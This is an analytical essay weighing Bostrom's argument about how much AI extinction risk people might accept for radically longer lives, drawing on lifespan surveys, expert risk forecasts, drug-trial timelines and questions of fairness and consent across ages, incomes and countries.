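Wage studies also cover only tiny risks, far below a 10% chance of death. Someone who takes a slightly dangerous job expects to survive and spend the money, so his choice is poor evidence of how he would treat a gamble with a serious chance of death.

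### How long people say they want to live

When people are asked how long they want to live, their answers are usually modest unless they are promised good health. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 178* (2025), 8,750 American adults gave the age they would want to live to if they had a choice. The average was 91. Only 6% chose an age from 101 to 120, and 5% chose 121 or more. The question didn't mention health, and the highest age people could enter was 200. Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they’re 91* (2025) reports that men wanted to reach 93 on average and women 88, although women live longer.

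Taken literally, the average answer gives a low risk cutoff. A 40-year-old American has about 41 years left. If she wants to live to 91 and places no value on anything after that, successful AI could add at most ten years she values. She should accept a risk of up to about 20%, or 10% if she also discounts future years at 3%. If she wants to live to 120, the cutoffs are 49% and 23%.

The average answer probably reflects the health people expect to have at 91. In *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016) asked 1,000 people whether they would like to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. When told they would keep a youthful mind or a youthful body but not both, 65% chose 85. When told they would keep both, 80% chose 120 or more, and 42% wanted to live indefinitely. In a second sample of 1,500, promising health raised the share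 who wanted to reach 120 from 57% to 74%, a much smaller change.

The answer options may have pushed these numbers up, because someone who wanted to live to 100 had to pick either 85 or 120. Some of the researchers also belonged to groups that promote longer life. *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications* (Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 survey of 2,003 adults in Singapore with very different results. When asked how long they would want to live if they could keep their best physical and mental health forever, about 65% chose between 60 and 90 years, and only about 8% wanted to live beyond 120. Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues suggest that culture may partly explain these results, and cite an earlier survey in which Americans and Germans wanted longer lives than people in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

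British answers also vary with the question. In 2018, YouGov asked people how long they would want to live if they stopped aging and were guaranteed good health. 17% wanted to live forever, while 40% didn't want to live past 100. In YouGov's *Will it be possible to live forever?*, 41% said they would like to live forever if they could stop aging, stay at whatever age they liked best and keep their mental abilities, while 42% said they would not. Theos/Faraday's *Science & Religion* (2022) asked 5,153 people whether they would like to live forever if scientists could engineer it, without promising good health. 19% said yes and 60% said no.

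How long people say they want to live may not predict much about what they would do. In the Singapore survey, about a third of respondents were willing to take medications that might keep them healthy for longer, such as drugs already used for diabetes. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the length of life people wanted was unrelated to whether they would take the drugs. Their willingness depended on whether they thought the drugs worked, how much they worried about chronic disease, and how risky and ethically troubling they found the drugs.

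Americans also seem reluctant to give up much for extra years. In a National Geographic survey of 1,000 adults, reported in *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026), a third said they would give up alcohol forever for ten more healthy years, but only 16% would delay retirement and 15% would give up their favorite food. Nearly a fifth wouldn't give up anything. By the health department's figures, ten extra years at the end of an average 40-year-old's life are worth more than $1 million even after discounting. Either the respondents value extra years far less than that, or they didn't take the question very seriously.

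The same survey suggests that people care more about avoiding decline than about living longer. If they could, 61% would stop their bodies from aging at a particular age. But 64% would accept a shorter life free of physical and mental decline over a longer one with the frailty that can come with aging. Respondents were also cautious about risks that individual volunteers would choose to take. When told of dangers such as cancer from experimental longevity treatments, 48% wanted trials to go ahead only with extreme caution, and 13% wanted them to move rapidly.

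For Bostrom's purposes, these surveys are most informative about people who don't want much longer lives. Someone who would turn down 200 healthy years even without any risk has no reason to risk death for them. People who say they want to live forever may still refuse a 10% risk of dying to get it, and none of the surveys measured what risk they would accept.

### Whether seventy years are enough

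Some people who would decline centuries of healthy life may think an ordinary lifespan is enough. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. On this view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little, because a person is like a cup that can hold only so much life.

He distinguishes this from the "fair innings" argument in bioethics, which says that people who haven't yet had a normal lifespan have a stronger claim to medical care. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would become 500 years, but the full cup would stay at seventy.

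On the full-cup view, the main benefit of longer life is that fewer people would die young. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 36 of the 40 years until seventy. Even a perfect cure for aging and disease would add only four years that count, so the risk cutoff is 10%. If AI also made life twice as good, the cutoff would rise to 55%. Bostrom agrees that this view would justify waiting considerably longer for superintelligence, because young people could lose most of a full life if the launch failed.

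But he thinks people who hold this view confuse old age with the things that now come with it: illness, pain, loneliness, dependence and little to look forward to. Understandably, people don't want many more years like that. If AI restored their youth and their friends and family lived on too, he sees no reason life should stop being worth having just because seventy years had passed.

This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses longer life because they dread being frail, and it is supported by the survey by Donner and colleagues, in which promising health had a large effect. The reply doesn't fully answer people who would decline the extra centuries even in perfect health, such as many of those in Singapore. Some of them may not have been able to picture such a life, but others may have pictured it and not wanted it.

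Bostrom also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or over. Given the choice between a year in their current health and a shorter time in excellent health, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month. The people who would make medical decisions for them expected them to give up more. When asked again a year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

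The patients' answers are strong evidence that life after 80 can be very valuable to the people living it, even in poor health. They also suggest that younger people who say they would rather die at 80 than grow frail may change their minds. But the patients were deciding about a single year, and a person can want one more year at every age without wanting, at 30, to risk their life for a thousand more.

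Some evidence suggests that enthusiasm for longer lives fades as the lifespans on offer increase. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey of 198 British people who chose between imaginary societies. Most preferred a small population with long lives to a much larger one with shorter lives. For example, 69% chose 2 million people living to 100 over 64 million living to 75. The preference began to reverse once people were living to 150, and only 52% chose the smaller population when its members lived to 200. The sample is small, and respondents were judging societies, not their own futures. Still, their answers fit a view between Bostrom's and the full cup, on which a second healthy lifetime is worth a great deal but a tenth is worth much less.

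## How likely AI is to lengthen lives, and how likely to end them

Whether people should gamble on AI depends on the odds as well as on how much they value extra centuries of life. Bostrom's 97% cutoff assumes that people will live 1,400 years if launching AI doesn't kill everyone. Forecasters expect much less, and their estimates of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe differ by more than a factor of 100.

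### How much AI might lengthen lives

The best-known case for fast gains is Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, and suggests that this might double the human lifespan to about 150 years. A 33-year-old who would otherwise live to 73 would then have 117 more years instead of 40, which puts the cutoff at 66% without discounting or 30% at a 3% discount rate. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, says leaders of AI companies forecast a near future in which AI cures all diseases.

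Amodei points out that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, so another doubling would continue the trend. But much of that gain came from saving infants and children, and rich countries can't repeat it. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that life expectancy in the longest-lived countries has risen more slowly since 1990. They concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century unless medicine can markedly slow aging. This doesn't refute the optimists, because they expect AI to make that possible.

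AI experts are also cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed them in June and July 2026 for *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert expected US life expectancy to rise from 79 years now to 85 by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and to 95 if it progresses rapidly, matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. If everyone alive today gained the ten years that separate the two forecasts, the cutoff would be 20% without discounting and 9% at a 3% discount rate. Many would gain less, because they will die well before 2100.

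The same experts doubt that AI will make people much happier with their lives. People worldwide now rate their lives at 5.44 out of 10 on average, and most median forecasts for 2040 are around 5.5 or 5.6, even if AI progresses rapidly. These forecasts count against Bostrom's assumption, in many of his models, that life after a successful launch is twice as good, but they don't refute it, because people may rate their lives against whatever they are used to.

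The growth forecasts are lower than Jones's assumptions too. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 and sees only a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Using 5% instead of 10% lowers Jones's cutoff for faster growth alone from 4.9% to 3.2%.

### A small chance of a very long life

A median forecast of 95 years is compatible with a real chance of something far better. An expert could consider 95 the middle outcome and still think there is a one-in-ten chance that AI defeats aging. Suppose AI that goes well brings 1,400-year lives with probability q, and otherwise leaves people with their usual 40 years. Without discounting, the cutoff is:

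cutoff = 1 − 40 / (1400q + 40(1 − q))

| Chance of 1,400-year lives if AI goes well | No discounting | 1% discount rate | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 69% | 44% |
| 50% | 94% | 53% | 28% |
| 10% | 77% | 18% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 2% | 0.8% |

Someone who values every future year equally can accept a large risk from AI even if they strongly doubt it will lengthen lives. This no longer holds if they discount future years at 3%, because a 1,400-year life is then worth only 1.8 times as much as a 40-year one, and a 10% chance of it adds just 8% to the value of their life.

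For people who discount future years, a modest gain in lifespan can matter as much as a remote chance of living for centuries. If AI adds ten years of life whenever it fails to bring 1,400-year lives, the bottom two figures in the last column rise from 7% and 0.8% to 14% and 10%.

Doubt that AI will greatly lengthen lives also makes waiting more attractive, since people who die during the wait stand to lose less. With a 3% discount rate and a 20% AI risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 2.6 years if very long lives are certain to follow, and about 20 years if the chance of them is only 10%.

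### How quickly treatments reach people

In Bostrom's models, death rates fall as soon as superintelligence launches successfully. New drugs take much longer to help anyone, even when AI designs them.

Rentosertib is being tested as a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. AI helped choose the protein it blocks and design the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported in July that patients in an early trial who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98.4 ml more air on average after 12 weeks. On September 9 the company announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. It called the trial the world's first Phase 3 test of a drug from generative AI.

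*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) quotes Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, who said AI can produce a candidate drug in 9 to 18 months, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic". The trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each. Insilico plans to enroll the last patient in November 2028, see first results by December 2029 and win approval by September 2030. It identified the target protein at the end of 2019, so approval would come almost eleven years later if nothing goes wrong.

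Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that came partly from computer simulation and machine learning, is further along. The US Food and Drug Administration is reviewing it and should decide in mid-March, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

Neither drug treats aging. Zhavoronkov hopes that rentosertib's target affects aging in general, but says the company needs more experiments to prove it. A trial would need far more than 52 weeks to show that a drug makes healthy people live longer, because few of them die in a year. Blood markers of aging could give faster answers, but only once researchers know that changing the markers lengthens lives.

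Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so a drug with a dramatic effect would need less testing. That seems right for deadly diseases, but approving a drug doesn't mean everyone can get it. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, although all three are treatable. The median expert expects them to kill 500,000 people in 2050 even with rapid AI progress, compared with 1.65 million if progress is slow. Many of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters blamed poverty and weak health systems.

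Suppose a launch goes well but the treatments take 20 years to reach people. Without discounting, the cutoff falls only from 97% to 95%, because anyone who survives the 20 years still gains centuries. At a 3% discount rate, it falls from 44% to 21%, and to 2.6% if the treatments also have only a 10% chance of ever working.

Bostrom allows for this delay for AI just short of superintelligence, but not for superintelligence itself. Superintelligence might well shorten the delay by predicting side effects better or speeding up manufacturing, but assuming no delay at all makes an early launch look better.

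### Long life without superintelligence

Waiting for safer AI would be much less deadly if medicine could slow aging without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to put off the launch for 50 years. The first five years would carry today's risk of death and the remaining 45 about a tenth of it, so the whole wait would be about as deadly as nine and a half years at present rates. The treatment wouldn't need to exist yet, as long as people had good reason to expect it.

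Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away. He argues that even if people stopped dying altogether, launching superintelligence could eventually be best for those who prefer to have benefits sooner rather than later, provided that it would make life much better and safety work kept lowering the risk.

A critic of the forum version fairly objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to make such progress in the next 20 to 40 years. In his main results, Bostrom varies the discount rate, the attitude to risk and the rate of safety progress, but holds the death rate without superintelligence fixed. The gain from a launch is the difference between people's prospects with it and without it. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of bringing 1,400-year lives and ordinary medicine has a 10% chance, the cutoff is 76% without discounting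 and 23% at a 3% rate. If the two chances were equal, nobody should accept any extinction risk for longevity alone.

The forecast of 85 years by 2100 with slow AI progress suggests most experts don't expect ordinary medicine to defeat aging. But in that scenario AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. A world that stopped just short of superintelligence would have much better tools for medical research, and nobody has asked forecasters about that world.

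Another critic suggested preserving people's brains after death so that a later superintelligence might revive them. Bostrom replied that there is a fair chance current methods already preserve enough for revival, and may have for decades, but hardly anyone signs up. For someone who did sign up and expected a 50% chance of revival, dying during a pause would be about half as great a loss.

### Estimates of extinction risk

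Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that nobody has a scientific way to determine the odds that AI kills everyone. People who quote a probability of "doom" often mean different things by it, so interpreting an estimate requires knowing how the question was worded.

The largest survey, which Jones cites, is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 tournament, held a structured debate between people who disagreed about AI risk, and surveyed a panel in May and June 2026, as reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In February 2026, organizers of a summit on existential risk also polled attendees.

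| Who answered | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment (no date) | 5% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Skeptics in the debate | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned experts in the debate | The same | 20% |
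| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | The same | 10% |
| 59 summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

The researchers' answers varied widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their mean as 16.2%, more than three times the median. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the group repeated the survey in 2024 and that the results will be available soon.

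The estimates depend heavily on who takes part. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly reworded version of the researchers' question. The summit attendees mostly work on existential risk, so they too had probably already decided it was serious.

The 2026 panel's 10% is the most recent expert figure for rapid AI progress, but it includes catastrophes that most of humanity would survive. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimates for extinction were between a sixth and a quarter of those for catastrophes of this size. If the same ratio holds for the 2026 panel, its 10% implies roughly a 2% chance of extinction.

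Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. These estimates are more alarming, but they don't measure extinction risk, because "catastrophic" had a much lower threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

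*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the researchers' question. The models learned from what people have written about the subject, so their answers aren't independent evidence.

AI could also disempower people without killing them. One summit attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI took over, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, and that there would be a 25% chance of extinction. On his figures, a 20% chance of takeover gives each person about a 10% chance of dying from it. This estimate doesn't cover what the takeover would mean for the survivors.

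These differences matter much more to people who discount the future. At a 3% discount rate, launching AI with a 5% risk of death is better than never launching if AI that goes well has at least a 7% chance of bringing 1,400-year lives. The required chance rises to 32% for a 20% risk and falls to about 0.5% for the superforecasters' 0.38% risk. Without discounting, even a 20% risk requires only a 0.7% chance. People who count all years equally can therefore ignore most of the disagreement about extinction risk when comparing launching with never launching, but not when deciding how long to wait.

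### How fast safety work lowers the risk

Nobody has measured how much each year of safety work lowers the risk, and the rates in Bostrom's models are assumptions.

Repeated surveys of total risk can't show how much each year of safety work lowers it. A researcher who puts the total risk at 5% has presumably already allowed for future safety work. If that work goes as expected, the estimate should stay at 5% even as AI becomes safer. To measure progress, surveyors would need to ask how risky the same system would be if it launched now and if it launched after several more years of work. None of the surveys above included those questions.

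The 2026 panel comes closest. Its median estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 is 10% with rapid AI progress and 2% with slow progress. Forecasters explained that rapid progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. If slow progress simply delayed the same AI by ten years, the risk would fall by about 15% for each year of delay. If the delay were 20 years, it would fall by about 8% a year. The true rate is probably lower, because some of the difference must come from scenarios where very powerful AI arrives late in the century or not at all.

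Saeri and colleagues also asked their experts to suppose that governments and companies adopted practical safety measures. The number of risks given more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm fell from 18 to five. The chance of such harm from dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, was 21.5% without the measures and still above 10% with them, so the experts thought the measures would remove about half of it at most. Spread evenly over the five years, that is a reduction of at most 14% a year.

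Both figures are compatible with the 10% a year in many of the earlier examples, but they are opinions about a broader range of disasters than extinction, and they combine the effects of technical research with those of laws and other precautions. A fixed yearly rate may also be the wrong description, because developers keep building stronger systems. Researchers could make every existing model safer each year while each new one posed more risk than the last.

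### Outcomes worse than death

Bostrom's formula also leaves out permanent subjugation by the AI or by whoever controls it. A forum commenter raised this possibility and thought it was a typical result of nearly solving alignment, since an AI that obeyed a few powerful people would let them dominate everyone else forever.

Another commenter replied that machines that outperform humans at everything would remove the economic reason for servitude. Rulers would then harm people only if they wanted to, the commenter argued, and merely selfish ones might support everyone if it cost them almost nothing. The first commenter answered that powerful people often want to feel dominant, even when there is no profit in it. A third pointed to how humans treat animals. These arguments don't establish a probability, but the loss of any economic motive makes mass servitude less likely than history alone would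 suggest, though it does less to rule out cruelty by rulers whom nobody can remove.

The outcome could be bad enough to matter even if it is unlikely. Let b be its probability, and let k be how bad a year of it is compared with how good a year of life would be after success. Suppose it lasts as long as the good life would, because the same medicine keeps people alive. If L₀ is the length of life without superintelligence and L₁ the length after a launch, both discounted if necessary, the highest tolerable extinction risk is:

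cutoff = 1 − L₀/L₁ − b × (1 + k)

If b is high enough, the cutoff falls to zero, and people should refuse to launch even if AI has no chance of killing them. The table shows the value of b at which this happens when people would otherwise live 1,400 years.

| How bad a year of subjugation is, compared with how good a year of success is | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 49% | 22% |
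| 10 times as bad | 9% | 4% |
| 100 times as bad | 1% | 0.4% |

The answer depends mostly on k, and people disagree about whether any suffering could be a hundred times as bad as an excellent life is good.

For outcomes worse than death, the available forecasts cover only milder versions. The median expert on the 2026 panel saw a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues questioned saw a more than 10% chance that extreme centralization of power would cause catastrophic harm within five years, even with practical safety measures. But most people in today's authoritarian countries have lives worth living, so the chance of an outcome worse than death must be much smaller than either figure.

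Some safety research could lower the risk of extinction while raising the risk of subjugation. Teaching AI to obey its owners makes it less likely to kill everyone but gives them more power. If researchers work only on obedience during a pause, a launch might therefore become less deadly without becoming much safer for people who don't control the AI.

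## Whose preferences count when living people disagree

Bostrom's 97% cutoff assumes an average person with 40 years left, but people differ widely in life expectancy. Suppose AI that goes well would give everyone 60 more years. Someone with 10 years left would then have 70, so without discounting she should accept an extinction risk of up to about 86%. Someone with 60 years left would have 120, and should accept at most 50%. At a 70% risk, the first should favor launching the AI and the second should oppose it, even if they agree on all the facts.

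### The old and the young

The table extends the comparison to a 3% discount rate and to lives of 1,400 years.

| Years left without AI | 60 more years, no discounting | 60 more years, 3% discount rate | 1,400 years, no discounting | 1,400 years, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 66% | 99% | 76% |
| 40 | 60% | 27% | 97% | 44% |
| 60 | 50% | 18% | 96% | 34% |

If people don't discount future years, the prospect of living 1,400 years brings them close to agreement about whether to launch, but they still disagree sharply about when. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the 0.07% yearly death rate that Bostrom assumes for everyone after a successful launch, so she loses almost nothing by waiting until she begins to age. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, while her death rate doubles every eight years. Without discounting, she should wait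 about 19 years, until the risk is just under 3%. An 80-year-old has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, so he should want to launch immediately at any risk below about 32%.

One forum critic complained that the paper takes the standpoint of someone over 60 with cancer and no family. That is unfair, because the paper models people with 40 years left. But the timing models use a 2.5% yearly death rate, about what people in their early seventies face in rich countries, so the short waits they produce suit people that age better than a typical 30-year-old.

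The old stand to gain this much only if the treatments arrive quickly. Suppose the 60 extra years go only to people who survive until the treatments reach them. With a 20-year delay, the undiscounted cutoff falls from 86% to 45% for the person with 10 years left, and from 50% to 42% for the person with 60. With a 30-year delay, the cutoffs are 23% and 38%, so the younger person should accept more risk than the older one. Even these cutoffs are too high for the older person, because they assume a constant death rate, when in fact very few people of 80 live to 100.

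### Priority to the worst off

Many policy analysts give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favors an earlier launch. Other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose from a launch and more to gain. The old and the sick may also die before a safer launch is possible. If the person with 10 years left and the person with 60 count equally, a launch raises their combined life expectancy at any risk below 63%. If the older one counts double, the limit rises to 69%.

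Bostrom also lists people with high discount rates among those who should want to launch early. This is true only if AI makes life much better as well as longer. In the version of his model without a gain in quality of life, a higher discount rate always lengthens the wait.

People in the poorest countries have less time to wait, on average, than people in the richest, even though poor countries have younger populations. Bostrom points out that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average remaining years is considerably smaller because of the difference in age.

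Who is worst off also depends on which years count. Priority goes to the old, who want speed, if having few years left makes someone badly off, and to the young, who can wait, if having lived few years does. Bostrom rejects counting years lived, using the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who both have a genetic condition that will kill them at 30. A single dose of a therapy would let one of them live to 50. He thinks their claims to it are equally strong, or that the 20-year-old's is stronger.

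He finds it more plausible to count a person's total lifespan. In rich countries, people now aged about 80 probably have the shortest total lifespans, because younger people can hope for decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already lived longer. Most people are younger than 80, so this measure gives the young less weight and again favors speed. He leaves the answer open for poor countries, where many infants die. The full-cup view, which holds that years beyond about 70 add little, gives priority to the young and so favors waiting.

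All of these measures compare the lives people would have without superintelligence, and leave out the lives they would have if the launch failed. A five-year-old who died in a failed launch would have lived far fewer years than an 80-year-old who dies waiting. By the total-lifespan measure, children killed by AI would be among the worst-off people in any outcome, so priority to the worst off can also favor caution. Even without that priority, the young have more years to lose. If the launch kills both people in the opening example, the younger one loses 60 of their combined 70 remaining years.

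Supporters of an early launch can answer that an old person who dies during the delay certainly loses the extra 60 years, while a launch only puts the child at risk. That answer is strong when the risk is 1% but much weaker when it is 20%, especially if a few years of safety work would remove most of the danger.

### The rich and the poor

Jones reaches a similar conclusion about poverty by looking at consumption instead of lifespan. Extra money does more for poor people than for rich people, who also have more to lose, so poor people should be more willing to gamble their lives on much higher living standards.

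The average American in Jones's model consumes about $40,000 a year. The table shows what his formulas give at other levels of consumption, with gamma (the curvature of utility over consumption) set to 2.

| Consumption per year | Value of a year of life, in years of one's own consumption | Cutoff if AI brings 10% growth | Cutoff if AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.75 | 21% | 42% |
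| $20,000 | 2.5 | 10% | 33% |
| $40,000 | 6 | 4.9% | 29% |
| $80,000 | 13 | 2.4% | 27% |

If AI only speeds up growth, the poorest person in the table should accept almost nine times as much risk as the richest. If AI also lengthens lives, they disagree much less, because both value a longer life.

The model is least reliable for poor people, the group it implies would accept the most AI risk. For someone who consumes $10,000 a year, it values a year of life at less than that year's consumption. Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's objection that anyone would give up their consumption rather than lose it along with their life. Below about $5,700 a year, the model implies that life is worse than death, yet billions of people live on less than that and plainly want to stay alive. With a gamma of 1, the problem disappears for anyone who consumes more than about $100 a year. Jones is probably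 right that the poor have more to gain from growth, but the model can't show how much more risk they should accept.

The poor also have to receive the gains. If AI makes its owners rich while a farm worker's income keeps growing at the usual 2%, the growth from AI gives the worker no reason to accept any risk. Medical advances likewise give the poor a reason to accept risk only if the poor can get them. World Economic Forum (2018) describes a common worry, shared by the philosopher John Harris and participants in a Pew survey, that only the rich would get life extension.

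A modest difference in access to treatment could reverse Bostrom's conclusion that the poor should accept more risk than the rich. Suppose a poor person has 38 years left, a rich person has 42, and successful AI would give each of them 60 more. If both are sure to get the treatments, the poor person should accept a risk of up to 61% and the rich person up to 59%. Once the poor person's chance of treatment drops below about 90%, she should accept less risk than the rich person. If her chance is one in four, she should accept at most 28%. Anyone arguing for an early launch on behalf of the poor therefore needs a plan for getting the treatments to them.

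### What a life is worth in different countries

The value of a statistical life (VSL) rises with income because richer people can pay more for safety, and it rises faster when gamma is higher. In Jones's model with a gamma of 2, a year of life is worth $50,000 to someone who consumes $20,000 a year and about $1 million to someone who consumes $80,000. With a gamma of 1, the figures are about $106,000 and $535,000.

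An analyst adding up the benefits of AI safety can count only Americans, using the US VSL, or count everyone, using either a different VSL for each country or the same one for all. Take a program that would cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. At a VSL of $10 million, it is worth $1,000 to each American, or $340 billion in total. If people elsewhere have an average VSL of $1 million (a made-up figure), the program is worth about $1.1 trillion to the whole world. If the analyst uses $10 million for everyone, it is worth $8 trillion. If the program cost $500 billion, its benefits would exceed its cost under both worldwide counts but not under the count of Americans alone. If it cost $3 trillion, its benefits would exceed its cost only with the same VSL for everyone.

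Counting only Americans ignores about 96% of the people whom AI might kill. Using a separate value of life for each country reflects what people there would pay to reduce their risk, but it makes an American's death count ten times as much as a foreigner's, and Americans then account for 31% of the worldwide benefit. A single value avoids this, but it implies that someone who lives on $3,000 a year would pay $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 cut in risk, which nobody that poor would do. Using the US value for everyone makes sense if rich countries pay for the program, but it would be a bad way to set a tax on poor ones.

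The choice of units can also reverse the decision about whether to launch. Suppose AI would bring 10% growth, no gain in lifespan and a 5% risk of extinction. Under the table's assumptions, the gamble is bad for someone who consumes $80,000 a year and good for someone who consumes $20,000. In dollars, the first person loses about $1.4 million and the second gains about $170,000, so one rich objector outweighs eight poor supporters. In units of satisfaction, the poor person's gain is nearly twice the rich person's loss, so one supporter outweighs one objector. US agencies avoid this problem among Americans by using one average VSL for rich and poor.

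### Who may accept the risk for everyone

The few companies and governments that control advanced AI are risking billions of other people's lives, whereas a heart patient who chooses surgery risks only their own. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares this to a taxi ride in which the driver offers to jump the gap in an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing you and your family. You would refuse, but the driver did ask you first. Häggström points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked few if any of the eight billion people whose lives might depend on his company's decisions.

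The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a precedent. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them examined the question and found this very unlikely, though they wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead without the public's knowledge.

Medical informed consent doesn't extend easily to such cases. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that consent requires a right to opt out. If everyone has that right, one person can block any project that affects the whole world, but without it some people bear the risk without having agreed to it. Häggström thinks such a veto would have stopped much of the technological progress that made the world rich. He argues instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand, and says we have nothing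 like this now.

Any consent would also have to cover the total risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

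### Sums, votes and vetoes

Suppose three people have 10, 40 and 60 years left, and AI offers each of them 60 more. Adding up their years gives a maximum tolerable risk of 62%. A majority vote sets it at 60%, and giving each person a veto sets it at 50%. The three methods give similar results here because all three people want the extra years.

Majority voting and adding up the years people value give very different answers when some people don't want much longer lives. One reader of Bostrom's forum post asked whether analysis should start from people who want to live for centuries or from the many who find the idea repellent. Suppose 60% of people are content with the 40 years they have left and place no value on more, while 40% would value all 1,400 years of an extended life. A majority would reject any extinction risk, but adding up the years people value would make a risk of up to 93%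 acceptable, or 24% at a 3% discount rate.

Without discounting, if one person in 300 wanted a 1,400-year life, adding up everyone's benefits would support taking a 10% risk of killing everyone, against the wishes of the other 299. At a 3% discount rate, about 14% of the population would have to want such a life for the same result. Anyone who recommends a launch because it raises total or average life expectancy is adding up benefits in this way, usually without saying so.

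Economists often defend adding up gains and losses across people by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers. But a failed AI launch would kill everyone, so no compensation could be paid afterward. The enthusiasts could pay the others in advance, but someone who values the rest of her life at $10 million might want $1 million or more to accept a 10% risk of death, and she would have little time to use the money if the launch failed.

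A majority vote stops a small group of enthusiasts from imposing a deadly risk on everyone, but it lets 51% of voters impose that risk on the other 49%. It also leaves out people under 18, who are roughly three in ten of the world's population and have the most years to lose. If only Americans vote, it leaves out most of the world too. Häggström wants a solid worldwide majority, which would be much harder to win than an election in the country where the AI companies are based.

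A veto over the launch best protects people who refuse the risk, but it offers nothing to those who are dying. An 80-year-old could claim an equal right to veto a delay that will probably outlast her. The two vetoes can't both hold, so someone must decide whether launching or delaying requires permission. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, which is a reason to require permission for the launch. That reason is weaker for someone who counts only how many people live and for how long, as Bostrom's models do.

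One compromise would be to launch only when most people in every age group accept the risk. A single objector couldn't block the launch, and no generation could impose the risk on another. But this would favor the young. In the earlier example, it would mean waiting about 19 years for the 20-year-olds to accept the risk, and few of today's 80-year-olds would live that long. Governments could reduce the conflict by spending more on safety research and on treatments for aging, since faster progress on either would help both groups.

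### What people say about the pace of AI

Most American adults want AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September 2026, the same month that Amodei called for slower progress. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right. The poll used a random sample of households and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

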